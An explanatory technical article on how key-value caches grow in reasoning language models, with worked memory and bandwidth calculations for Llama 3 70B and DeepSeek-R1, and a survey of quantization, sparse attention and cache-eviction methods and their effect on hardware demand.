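# Key-value cache growth in reasoning models and its effect on hardware demand

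## What the key-value cache stores and how to calculate its size

A key-value cache, or KV cache, stores intermediate results while a language model reads a request and writes a reply. It holds two sets of vectors for every token (a word or a piece of a word). The model computes these vectors once and reuses them for each later token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and during generation it normally occupies the same fast memory as the model.

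When chatbots gave short answers to short questions, the key-value cache was mostly a problem for the engineers who ran them. It now affects how much memory data centers need, because reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer and agents keep long histories of their work. Tokens per request have multiplied, but some developers have cut the memory each token takes by a factor of ten or more.

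### Why a model keeps keys and values

English text averages about four characters per token. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 3.94 for its tokenizer. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers.

Each layer contains an attention step, in which a token takes in information from the tokens before it. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the token's vector. Attention compares the query with all the keys to obtain a set of weights, then adds up the values using those weights (Shazeer, 2019, *Fast Transformer Decoding*). A token's key therefore helps determine how much of its value later tokens receive. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, which each have their own, shorter vectors.

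In models of this type, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens can't change its keys and values, and the model needs to compute them only once. The model can discard each query after the step that produced it, because no later step uses it.

Without a cache, the model would have to send the whole preceding text through every layer again for each new token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of the same length, about 2,000 tokens pass through the layers with a cache, compared with about 1.5 million without one. The total is so much larger because generating the first new token requires processing 1,000 tokens, the second 1,001, and so on.

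### Prefill and decode

Suppose the input is "The capital of France is" and each word is one token. In the first phase, prefill, the accelerator (a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU) runs all five tokens through the first layer at once. The layer computes a query, key and value for each token and writes the keys and values to the cache. "France" attends to "The", "capital", "of" and itself, while "is" attends to all five tokens. Each later layer repeats this with the previous layer's output and adds its own keys and values to the cache. After the last layer, the model uses the vector for "is" to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks "Paris".

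At this point the cache has five entries in each layer and none for "Paris". Decode, the second phase, begins when "Paris" enters the first layer on its own. The layer computes one query, one key and one value, adds the key and value to its cache as a sixth entry, and compares the query with all six keys. After the last layer, the system picks another token, perhaps a full stop, which goes through the layers the same way and adds a seventh entry to each. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token.

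Prefill and decode load the hardware differently. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares prefill to training, because it does a lot of arithmetic in parallel and its speed is usually limited by that arithmetic. Decode handles one token per request at a time and spends most of its time waiting for memory. Operators often run the two phases on separate servers and must then transfer the cache between them.

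With caching, the model in the earlier example reads an earlier token's keys and values from memory 1.5 million times instead of recomputing them. For a prompt of *S* tokens and a reply of *T* tokens, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the number of cached positions read as *TS* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2. The second term grows with the square of the reply's length, which matters for models that write long replies. For a model like Llama 3 70B, a single request with a 128K-token prompt and 32K tokens of output requires reading roughly 1.5 million gigabytes in total.

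A token the model writes takes up as much cache space as one it reads, and this includes the reasoning tokens it writes before its answer. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hold Onto That Thought* that reasoning traces can be hundreds to thousands of tokens longer than the prompt, so a one-line mathematics problem can produce a large cache.

### The size formula

For one request, the size of the cache is a plain product:

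**bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × context length**

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Head dimension is the length of each key or value vector, and context length is the number of tokens the request currently holds, including both those read and those written. The model's design and number format determine all the factors before context length, and multiplying those factors together gives the number of bytes per token.

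Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads. Its 64 query heads divide a vector of 8,192 numbers, so the head dimension is 128. With 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes to the cache, which reaches about 42 GB at 128,000 tokens. Singh (2026) notes in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that the model's weights, the parameters fixed in training, take 140 GB in the same format. Li and colleagues give 40 GiB for the same cache, which agrees with the 42 GB figure because their "128K" means 131,072 tokens and a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.

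A server that handles several requests at once needs enough memory for all their caches. On this model, one hundred requests of 32K tokens each need about a terabyte. TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026) includes batch size, the number of requests that an accelerator decodes together, as a factor in its formula. This gives the same total if all the requests are the same length.

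Real systems use more memory than the formula gives because software has to reserve space before it knows how long a reply will be. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) found that only 20% to 38% of the memory reserved for caches held token data in the serving systems it examined. It proposed allocating memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as a request grows, and this method is now standard. Singh puts the remaining waste below 4%, so the formula is a good guide for current software.

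### How attention designs change the formula

Multi-head attention, the original design, gives each query head its own keys and values. Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all query heads share a single set of keys and values. On a small translation model, this cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, with a slight loss of quality.

In grouped-query attention, which lies between these two designs, several query heads share one set of keys and values. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted T5 XXL, an existing multi-head model, to the other two designs and compared all three. Multi-head attention took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average, grouped-query attention with eight groups took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1, and multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. Most of the tests were summarization tasks, and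 Ainslie and colleagues concede that the usual metric for summaries is flawed. Llama 3 and many other models have since used grouped-query attention. It changes only the number of key-value heads in the formula. Llama 3 70B has 8, and with 64 it would need 336 GB of cache at 128,000 tokens.

Latent attention, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses, replaces a larger part of the formula. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each layer compresses the token's vector into a much shorter one, from which the model can derive the keys and values of every head. The cache holds only this compressed vector and a small extra key that encodes the token's position. A single width therefore replaces the factors "2 × key-value heads × head dimension". In DeepSeek-V3, it is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference*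 (2026) reports a 57-fold reduction compared with a hypothetical DeepSeek-V3 that uses full multi-head attention. Compared with the 2,048 numbers per layer that Llama 3 stores, the reduction is about 3.6-fold.

The saving also depends on what the software stores. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates that the small DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs 31,104 bytes per token if the server keeps the compressed vectors, and 276,480 if it keeps the expanded keys and values.

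The next table applies the formula to six models, with cached values stored as 16-bit numbers. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen figure from *Minima-KV* (2026), and the others from Singh.

| Model | Parameters | Attention | Numbers per token and layer | Layers counted | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | multi-head | 10,240 | 40 | 819,200 |
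| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | grouped-query | 2,048 | 80 | 327,680 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | grouped-query | 2,048 | 126 | 516,096 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | latent | 576 | 60 | 69,120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | latent | 576 | 61 | 70,272 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | grouped-query in a quarter of layers | 2,048 | 16 | 65,536 |

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to the size of its key-value cache. DeepSeek-V2 has 18 times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B but needs about a twelfth of the cache memory per token (0.07 MB against 0.82 MB). *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports a 557 MB cache for about 3,800 tokens in Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. That is about 147,000 bytes per token, twice the figure for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

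Qwen3.6-27B has a low figure for a different reason. Three in four of its layers use a mechanism whose memory doesn't grow with the length of the text, so the formula counts only the other 16 layers. The table leaves out this fixed memory, which still takes up space for each request. Quantization reduces another factor, the bytes per number, by storing numbers in fewer bits. At 8 bits, this model needs 32,768 bytes per token.

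A model that stores fewer bytes per token can still need a larger cache if it has a longer context window, the maximum number of tokens it supports. Llama 2 13B has a window of about 4,000 tokens, and its cache takes 3.4 GB when the window is full. Llama 3.1 70B stores only 40% as many bytes per token, but its window of 128,000 tokens is 32 times as long, so its full cache takes 42 GB.

### Where the bytes go

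A memory's capacity is the number of bytes it holds, and its bandwidth is the number of bytes it can deliver per second. A memory can be high in one and low in the other. Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for single units of three kinds of memory. The last column, added here, divides the 42 GB cache by the bandwidth to give the time needed to read the cache once.

| Unit | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Time to read 42 GB |
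|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.026 seconds |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 0.8 seconds |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 10 seconds |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the accelerator and joined to it by a very wide connection. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has eight such stacks. DDR5 is the current generation of ordinary DRAM, which serves as a server's main memory. Flash, used in solid-state drives, keeps its contents without power but wears out with repeated writing. The flash card could hold 97 of the example caches, but a model that decoded directly from it would generate only one token every ten seconds, because it must read the whole cache for each token. Servers use many units in parallel, which raises all these speeds without eliminating the differences between them.

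SRAM, the fourth kind, is on the processor chip. It is the fastest kind. It also costs the most per byte because each bit takes several transistors. A hundred megabytes would hold about 300 tokens of Llama 3 70B's cache. Ma and Patterson write that Cerebras and Groq, two companies that built chips around SRAM alone, later had to add external DRAM because language models had become too large for those chips.

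Faster memory generally costs more, though the price ratios shifted in 2026. HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. TrendForce expected the gap to shrink to between one and two times by the end of 2026 as ordinary DRAM became more expensive. Flash is still far cheaper. NAND Research (2026) found that the price of a one-terabyte consumer drive had doubled to nearly $90, or about nine cents per gigabyte.

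### Shared weights, separate caches

Weights and caches share the same HBM. The weights stay in memory while the server runs, and every request uses the same copy. During decode, the server reads the weights once to advance the whole batch by one token, but it must also read a separate cache for each request. Adding users therefore reduces the weight memory and weight reads per request, but not the memory and reads each cache needs. This difference determines when the caches fill memory and slow generation.

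The 2023 PagedAttention paper describes how a 13-billion-parameter model uses the memory of a 40 GB GPU. The weights take about 65% of it, or 26 GB. If key-value caches filled the remaining 14 GB, they would hold about 17,000 tokens across all users, based on Llama 2 13B's cache size per token.

When requests begin with identical text, such as the same system instructions, a server can compute the cache for that text once and keep a single copy for all of them. The match has to run from the first token because, from the second layer onwards, a token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so the same paragraph after a different opening has a different cache. *KV-LTM* calculates that a 500-token instruction takes 65.5 MB at 131,072 bytes per token, however many sessions use it.

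### Four quantities that set demand

Total cache memory depends on bytes per token, tokens per request, the number of requests held at once, and how long the system keeps each cache. Model designers control the bytes per token. The number of tokens per request depends on users and on how much a model reasons. TrendForce, citing Nvidia, reports that average output per question has grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens.

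How long a cache is kept used to need little attention, because servers deleted it as soon as the reply was complete. Li and colleagues describe a shift towards keeping caches for later turns of a conversation, or for other requests with the same opening. *KV-LTM* treats saved caches as a personal assistant's long-term memory. In its example with an 8-billion-parameter model, a year of sessions takes up more than a terabyte.

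The average number of caches a system holds equals the number of requests that arrive per second times the number of seconds it keeps each cache. Suppose ten requests arrive every second, each with 10,000 tokens on Llama 3 70B, so each cache takes 3.3 GB. If the server deletes each cache after 30 seconds, it holds 300 of them, or about 1 TB. If it keeps them for an hour in case the user returns, it holds 36,000, or 118 TB. Nearly all of those are idle at any moment. Idle caches take up capacity but need hardly any bandwidth, so the system can move them to slower, cheaper memory if it can bring them back in time.

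## Llama 3 70B: when the cache outgrows memory and slows generation

During decode, a server needs enough HBM to hold the active caches alongside the weights, and enough bandwidth to read them quickly. Both requirements are easy to calculate for Llama 3 70B, because every layer stores the same amount per token and generating each new token requires reading the entire cache. However, the model dates from 2024, and many newer ones store far less per token.

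### How many requests fit in memory

The capacity limit is reached when weights and caches no longer fit in memory. A server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, each with 192 GB of HBM, has 1,536 GB in total. The weights take 140 GB as 16-bit numbers, which leaves 1,396 GB for caches. At 327,680 bytes per token, that is enough for 4.26 million tokens, or about 2,130 requests of 2,000 tokens, 133 of 32,000 or 33 of 128,000.

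Actual servers hold somewhat fewer requests. Nvidia's specification for its eight-GPU DGX B200 server lists 1,440 GB of memory, which lowers the three figures to 1,983, 123 and 30. The serving software also needs working memory. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM allocates 90% of free memory to the cache by default, according to its benchmark guide, which lowers the figures further to 1,785, 111 and 27.

Adding chips increases the space for caches faster than it increases total memory. Singh calculates that a single 192 GB B200 has room for 159,000 tokens beside the weights. Eight of them have room for 27 times as many, because the server still stores only one copy of the weights. A 180 GB B200 has room for 122,000 tokens, less than one request at the model's maximum length. An H100, from Nvidia's previous generation, has 80 GB and can't hold the weights. Operators with long requests therefore have a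 reason to spread a model over more chips than its weights require.

This arithmetic assumes that the eight chips divide every cache evenly. Llama 3 70B allows that because it has eight key-value heads, one for each chip. Latent attention has no separate heads to divide, so the usual way of splitting a model leaves a full copy of the cache on every chip, according to vLLM (2026), an open-source serving project. The project's solution is to split the cache itself, so that each chip stores and reads only part of it.

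### How long each token takes

During decode, the time per step is at least the number of bytes read divided by the memory bandwidth. A B200 can read 8,000 GB per second. For one request with 128,000 tokens of context, it reads 140 GB of weights and 42 GB of cache at each step, which takes 22.7 milliseconds and gives 44 tokens per second. Reading the weights alone would take 17.5 milliseconds, so even a context this long adds only 30% to the time.

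A B200 consists of two processor dies, each with its own HBM, so the available bandwidth depends on where the software places the cache. Singh calculates that a cache spread over both dies' memory can use all 8,000 GB per second, while a die working on a cache kept entirely in its own memory gets half that.

With many requests, reading the caches takes up most of the time in each step. Eight B200s can read a combined 64,000 GB per second. If weights and caches fill all 1,536 GB of memory, each step takes 24 milliseconds to read it, whether it holds thousands of short requests or a few dozen long ones. Each user gets about 42 tokens per second in either case, but total output is much higher with the short requests because each step produces one token per request.

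| Context length | Requests | Tokens per second, all requests | Time to read memory | Time for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,130 | 88,800 | 24 ms | 17 ms |
| 32,000 | 133 | 5,550 | 24 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 128,000 | 33 | 1,390 | 24 ms | 0.9 ms |

The table applies Singh's formulas to the eight-chip server and leaves out the time the chips spend exchanging data. A context 64 times as long cuts the server's output by a factor of 64. To serve the same number of users at the same speed, an operator would need 64 times as many servers.

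The last column gives the time the processors would need if they ran at full speed. Each new token takes two operations per parameter, or 140 billion, plus 2.6 million operations per cached token. With short requests, the arithmetic takes almost three quarters as long as reading from memory. At 128,000 tokens, the processors have less than one millisecond of work in a 24-millisecond step.

### Why batching doesn't help with caches

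Engineers describe this balance with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it reads from memory. Each second, a B200 can perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations and read 8 trillion bytes, so it needs 281 operations per byte to keep its processors busy. With fewer operations per byte, the processors spend part of their time waiting for data.

A weight takes up two bytes, and each request uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so one request gives one operation per byte. With 32 requests, the chip reads the weight once and uses it for all 32, which gives 32 operations per byte. A large enough batch could in principle raise this part of the work to 281 operations per byte.

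In Llama 3 70B, eight query heads use each number in the cache, and each head performs one multiplication and one addition with it. That makes 16 operations for two bytes, or 8 per byte. Adding requests doesn't change this ratio, because each request has its own cache and so adds bytes in proportion to operations. At 8 operations per byte, a B200 can use less than 3% of its arithmetic speed.

The intensity of the whole step lies between these values and depends on the context length. For the server in the table, it is about 200 operations per byte at 2,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it is 2.6 for a single request, and by Singh's formula, adding more requests cannot raise it above 11.3.

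Hardware counters confirm that the ratio of operations to bytes read stays constant. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, profiled Mistral-7B on an H100. Four query heads share each key and value in that model, so the expected ratio is 4 operations per byte, and they measured between 3.8 and 4.0 in every configuration. With four requests of 512 tokens, the attention step used 28% of the memory bandwidth. With 258 such requests it used 92%, but performed fewer than 6 trillion operations per second on a chip capable of 989 trillion. Four requests of about 16,600 tokens used 87% of the bandwidth, so a few long requests can saturate it about as fully as hundreds of short ones.

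Once memory bandwidth runs out, a larger batch adds little throughput. In earlier tests with OPT-2.7B, a small Meta model, *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) reported 225 tokens per second with one request and 7,607 with a batch of 256, a 34-fold increase. The even smaller OPT-1.3B came close to its maximum throughput with only 40% of its cache memory in use.

By the same calculation, eight B200s running Llama 3 70B with 16 requests of 128,000 tokens produce about 1,260 tokens per second, or 79 per user. Increasing the batch to 33 requests roughly doubles the cache memory but raises total output by only 10%, and each user's speed drops to 42 tokens per second. An operator who cares about each user's speed may therefore leave some of the memory empty.

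Batching still helps at shorter lengths, where the weights make up more of the traffic. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes measurements of Llama 3.3 70B, a later version with the same dimensions, for inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Raising the target speed from 45 to 108 tokens per second per user, which requires smaller batches, cut the number of tokens a B200 processed per second by 61%.

Kiyawat and Skadron (2026), in *Reimagining LLM Inference Infrastructure with Memory-Centric KV Cache Servers*, cite findings that GPUs spend more than 70% of decode time waiting for memory. They therefore propose that data centers add large pools of cheaper memory, some with simple processors attached, instead of buying more GPUs to get more HBM. Their cost comparison is an estimate for hardware that no one sells as a finished product.

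### The traffic crossover

The traffic crossover is the context length above which a decode step reads more cache bytes than weight bytes. Setting the two equal gives

**traffic crossover = weight bytes ÷ (batch size × bytes per token)**

For one request to Llama 3 70B, the cache matches the 140 GB of weights at 427,200 tokens, since each token adds 327,680 bytes. A single request can't reach this crossover because the model supports only 128,000 tokens. With four requests, the crossover falls to about 107,000 tokens each, which is within the limit. Singh gives 13,400 tokens for a batch of 32 and 1,700 for a batch of 256. At the batch sizes operators use to keep costs down, a conversation of a few pages is enough to make the caches larger than the weights.

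The crossover also depends on the model and its number formats. With one request, Singh calculates a crossover of 122,500 tokens for Llama 3 8B and 1.57 million for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are far larger relative to its cache. Storing the weights in 8 bits halves the crossover, because the server reads half as many bytes of weights, and storing the cache in 8 bits doubles it.

The cache adds to the bytes read even before the crossover. Its share of those bytes equals the context length divided by the sum of the context length and the crossover. For Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens, that is 23% with one request and 91% with 32. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) reports that the share for Qwen3-8B with one request rises from 0.5% at 512 tokens to 24.2% at 32K.

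### What a smaller cache buys

Shrinking the cache speeds up only the part of each step that reads it. If a method reduces the cache bytes by a factor *c* and memory bandwidth sets the pace, then

**speedup = (weight bytes + cache bytes) ÷ (weight bytes + cache bytes ÷ *c*)**

Storing the cache in 2-bit instead of 16-bit numbers makes *c* equal to 8. For one request of 128,000 tokens, the cache shrinks from 42 GB to 5 GB, but the weights still take up 140 GB. The total therefore falls only from 182 GB to 145 GB, which makes decode 1.25 times as fast. For 32 such requests, the caches shrink from 1,342 GB to 168 GB and the total falls from 1,482 GB to 308 GB, which makes decode 4.82 times as fast.

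The next table shows how much the result depends on the workload. The figures for 128,000 tokens are from Singh, and those for 2,000 are calculated with the same formula.

| Reduction in cache bytes | Example | 32 requests of 2,000 tokens | 1 request of 128,000 tokens | 32 requests of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8-bit numbers | 1.07× | 1.13× | 1.83× |
| 4 times | 4-bit numbers | 1.11× | 1.21× | 3.12× |
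| 8 times | 2-bit numbers | 1.13× | 1.25× | 4.82× |
| 16 times | 2-bit numbers and eviction of half the tokens | 1.14× | 1.28× | 6.6× |

With short requests or a batch of one, even a 16-fold cache reduction barely helps. Singh argues that this explains much of the disagreement between published results, where one paper may report a speedup of 1.2 times and another 4 times for the same technique because they tested it at different context lengths and batch sizes. For the same reason, speedups from different methods don't multiply. At 512,000 tokens and a batch size of one, 2-bit storage gives a speedup of 1.91 times and halving a 16-bit cache gives 1.37 times. Using both gives 2.05 times, less than the product of the two (2.6), because the weights take up a larger share of what is left.

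The formula also applies to sparse attention, which reads only parts of the cache. This saves bandwidth, but the server can't hold more requests because the full cache stays in memory. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a method that could speed up decode by about 8.3 times at very long contexts. With one request of 8K tokens, where the cache accounts for at most 7% of the traffic, the measured speedup was 1.09 to 1.12 times.

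Quantization also frees memory for more requests, which the formula leaves out because it keeps the batch size fixed. With 2-bit storage, the eight B200s can hold 266 requests of 128,000 tokens instead of 33. If the operator fills the memory again, each step still takes at least 24 milliseconds. Users don't get faster replies, but the server produces eight times as many tokens in total.

### How the calculations compare with measurements

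Singh calculated these speeds, crossovers and speedups from published specifications rather than measuring them. The calculations assume that software reads memory at its full rated bandwidth and that converting between number formats takes no time.

The closest measurement is for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues timed it with one request at a time and steadily longer inputs. The time per token rose linearly with input length, as the calculation predicts. On a B200, it was 3.93 milliseconds plus 0.018 milliseconds for every thousand tokens in the cache. Dividing the cache bytes by the rated bandwidth gives 0.0164 milliseconds per thousand tokens, which is within about 10% of the measured increase.

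The calculation is less accurate for the fixed part. Reading 16 GB of weights should take 2 milliseconds on a B200, about half of the measured 3.93, which also includes delays unrelated to the cache. The cache therefore accounts for half the time only at a longer context, about 218,000 tokens on the B200 and 147,000 on the H100, compared with the 122,500 that Singh calculates from bytes alone. The B200 and H100 figures are extrapolated from measurements, because the model supports only 128,000 tokens.

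Other tests confirm that dividing bytes by bandwidth gives only a minimum time. In the single-request tests in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), the H100 reached a smaller fraction of its rated bandwidth than any other GPU. The much slower L4 generated tokens more cheaply. *Inference Arithmetic* cites benchmarks in which real systems running Llama 70B under load achieved 20% to 50% of their theoretical throughput.

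Gains from smaller caches can also fall short of the formula. Kübler and colleagues found that 8-bit storage cut the extra time per cached token on the H100 to 54% of its 16-bit value, close to the ideal 50%. They then ran eight requests at once, each with about 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. At that load, the formula predicts that decode should run about 1.4 times as fast, but the measured output rate rose by only 14.9%, partly because the total time includes prefill and other work that doesn't shrink with the cache.

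When memory is full, shrinking the cache can raise throughput by more than the formula's limit. Kurtić, Goin and Marques, in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on four H100s. In an offline test with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, an 8-bit cache gave the same throughput as a 16-bit one. When 300 requests arrived at once, it gave 2.6 times the throughput, although it only halved the cache size. At full length, those requests need 151 GB of 16-bit cache. The four GPUs have at most 180 GB left after loading the 16-bit weights, and the software needs some of that. The 16-bit server ran out of cache space and requests had to wait, so the slowest 1% took about 17 seconds or more to produce a first token. With the 8-bit cache, that figure was about 1.3 seconds.

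Kurtić and colleagues also found that compressing the cache can slow a server. TurboQuant, a method that stores most cached values in 3 or 4 bits, cut throughput on the same model to 66–75% of the 16-bit level. An H100 can compute directly with 8-bit numbers, but TurboQuant's software has to convert the cache back to 16 bits before each attention step. The 3-bit versions also lowered a reasoning model's scores by about 20 points on difficult mathematics and programming tests.

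Nvidia's benchmarks of Llama 3.3 70B, run with 4-bit weights on one B200 under maximum load, show that throughput falls as replies get longer. With 1,024 tokens of input, the GPU produced 6,842 output tokens per second when replies were 1,024 tokens long and 3,242 when they were 8,192 tokens long. A reply eight times as long therefore took about 17 times as much GPU time.

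## DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions: the memory cost of long reasoning

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. R1 often writes thousands of reasoning tokens before its answer, and each token adds 70,272 bytes to the cache because the model shares DeepSeek-V3's design. DeepSeek also trained several smaller Llama and Qwen models on R1's output. These distilled versions also reason at length, but they kept the attention design of the models they started from.

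Several of the small versions therefore need more cache per token than R1. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads, so it needs 131,072 bytes per token, or 4.2 GB for 32,000 tokens. For the same text, R1 needs 2.2 GB and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needs 6.3 GB. Kiyawat and Skadron estimate that for one request with 32K tokens of output, R1 reads 74 GB of weights and about 1 GB of cache in an average step. For 32 such requests on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version, they estimate that the caches account for 192 GB of a 228 GB total. Most of the tests below use R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which fits on one GPU, but they show a heavier cache burden than R1's design would.

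### A cache that grows during decode

When a user submits a long document, the server can calculate the size of the document's cache before decode begins. A reasoning model may start from a question of 200 tokens and write 2,000 or 30,000 more, and the server can't predict which. Thirty-two requests to R1-Distill-Llama-8B that each produce 32,000 tokens of output would need 135 GB of cache if they all finished together, but about half that if they started at different times.

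An operator who plans for the average length can admit more requests than one who reserves space for the maximum, but if too many requests run long, the server runs out of memory before they finish. It then has to pause some of them and either move their caches to other memory or delete the caches and recompute them later.

Long reasoning also requires far more reading from the cache than a long prompt that leaves a cache of the same size. A request with a 32,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer ends with 32,200 tokens in the cache, as does a request with a 200-token prompt and 32,000 tokens of output. During decode, the first reads 6.4 million cached positions and the second reads 518 million, about 80 times as many. These totals are also the cache size summed over all decode steps, so the second request occupies about 80 times as much memory over time.

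The factor is so large because total reading grows with the square of the output's length. Once the output is much longer than the prompt, doubling it roughly quadruples the total.

| Output tokens | Cached positions read | Cache bytes read | Weight bytes read, per request in a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 41,000 | 0.005 TB | 0.075 TB |
| 8,000 | 34 million | 4.4 TB | 4 TB |
| 16,000 | 131 million | 17 TB | 8 TB |
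| 32,000 | 518 million | 68 TB | 16 TB |

The table applies to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has 16 GB of weights. The bytes read for weights grow only in proportion to the output length, and the whole batch shares each read. The cache accounts for less than a tenth of the bytes read for a short chat reply, but about four fifths at 32,000 tokens.

### One long chain or several short ones

A system can also divide its tokens among several independent attempts at the same question and pick the most common answer. Eight attempts of 4,000 tokens produce as much text as one chain of 32,000, and the final cache is the same size if the attempts share one copy of the prompt. However, each attempt reads only its own tokens and the prompt, so the eight attempts read 9 TB of cache in total, compared with 68 TB for the single chain.

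Eight 4,000-token attempts finish in 4,000 steps, instead of the 32,000 needed for one long chain, because the accelerator decodes them as a batch. The server reads the weights an eighth as often and can free the cache memory much sooner. But no attempt can use what another has worked out, so the short attempts can't replace a long chain on a problem that takes 20,000 tokens of connected work.

Sharing the prompt saves little when the prompt is short. Eight separate copies of a 200-token question would add only 4% to the cache in this example. But with a 30,000-token document and eight answers of 1,000 tokens each, sharing cuts the cache from 248,000 tokens to 38,000.

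### How much longer outputs have become

The median output in 2023 traces from Microsoft's Azure cloud was between 100 and 200 tokens. Kiyawat and Skadron compare this with the 8,000 to 32,000 tokens that R1 and OpenAI's o1 routinely generate, and calculate a 40-fold to 160-fold increase in cache pressure. Because people tend to use reasoning models for harder questions, the comparison shows how much cache a single request can now require, but not how much the average request has grown.

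Nvidia's estimate of more than fivefold growth a year has a similar weakness. TrendForce reproduces the chart and credits it to Nvidia, but doesn't name the models, questions or dataset behind it. TrendForce's text gives 30,000 to 40,000 tokens per question, while its description of the chart gives 10,000 to 30,000 for reasoning models. Nvidia also sells the hardware that longer outputs require, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented them as a lasting source of demand for computing in a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026).

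If output did grow fivefold on the same model, each request's cache would end up five times as large, and total cache reading would rise about 25-fold. But developers have trained models to reach the same result with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at its low setting needed about 5 million for a similar score. Epoch AI adds that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less verbose after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

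That is almost a ninefold reduction in eight months. The figure comes from one benchmark at one level of accuracy, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many bytes of cache either model stores per token. Nvidia's chart shows the opposite trend, but both can be right, because tokens per question rise when developers let their best models work longer on harder problems and fall when a newer model does what an older one could already do.

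A reasoning model can cost more per answer than another model even when its price per token is lower, because it writes more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, including the extra tokens that recent models write. It finds that prices have fallen more slowly than earlier estimates indicated, and attributes this partly to longer outputs.

### How eviction works

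Eviction limits the cache to a fixed budget, however long the model reasons. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *BeaconKV*, describe the usual procedure. With a budget of 1,024 output tokens and their settings, it works like this:

1. The model writes normally until the cache holds 1,024 output tokens.
2. In each attention head, the software takes the queries of the most recent tokens, often the last 32, and calculates how much attention they give to every cached key.
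3. It combines these weights into one score per cached token, using either the average or the maximum.
4. It keeps the most recent tokens and the highest-scoring older ones, and deletes the other 128 tokens' keys and values.
5. The model writes another 128 tokens, and the software repeats the process.

By the end of a 16,384-token output, the software has deleted about 94% of the cache entries. Each step reads entries for at most 1,024 output tokens, so total reading grows in proportion to the output's length rather than its square.

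The model can't attend to text whose cache entries have been deleted, even though the text itself still exists. *KV Admission* (Huang, Hsiu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this permanent loss with sparse attention, which leaves skipped entries in memory. The paper proposes a small trained network that selects which tokens enter the long-term cache. This cut memory use by 36% to 69% on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B.

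R-KV refines the scoring by also penalizing tokens whose keys closely resemble others in the cache, because reasoning models repeat themselves. *ReasonAlloc* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps R-KV's scores but divides the budget unevenly across layers and heads. The paper reports that some heads need nearly 500 tokens to preserve 93% of their attention, while others in the same layer need fewer than 50. Its software measures each layer's needs in advance and adjusts the heads' shares every 128 tokens.

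This flexibility depends on heads having separate keys and values. In latent attention, all heads derive theirs from one compressed vector per token, so a server can't delete a token for one head and keep it for another. The results for the distilled models therefore don't apply directly to R1.

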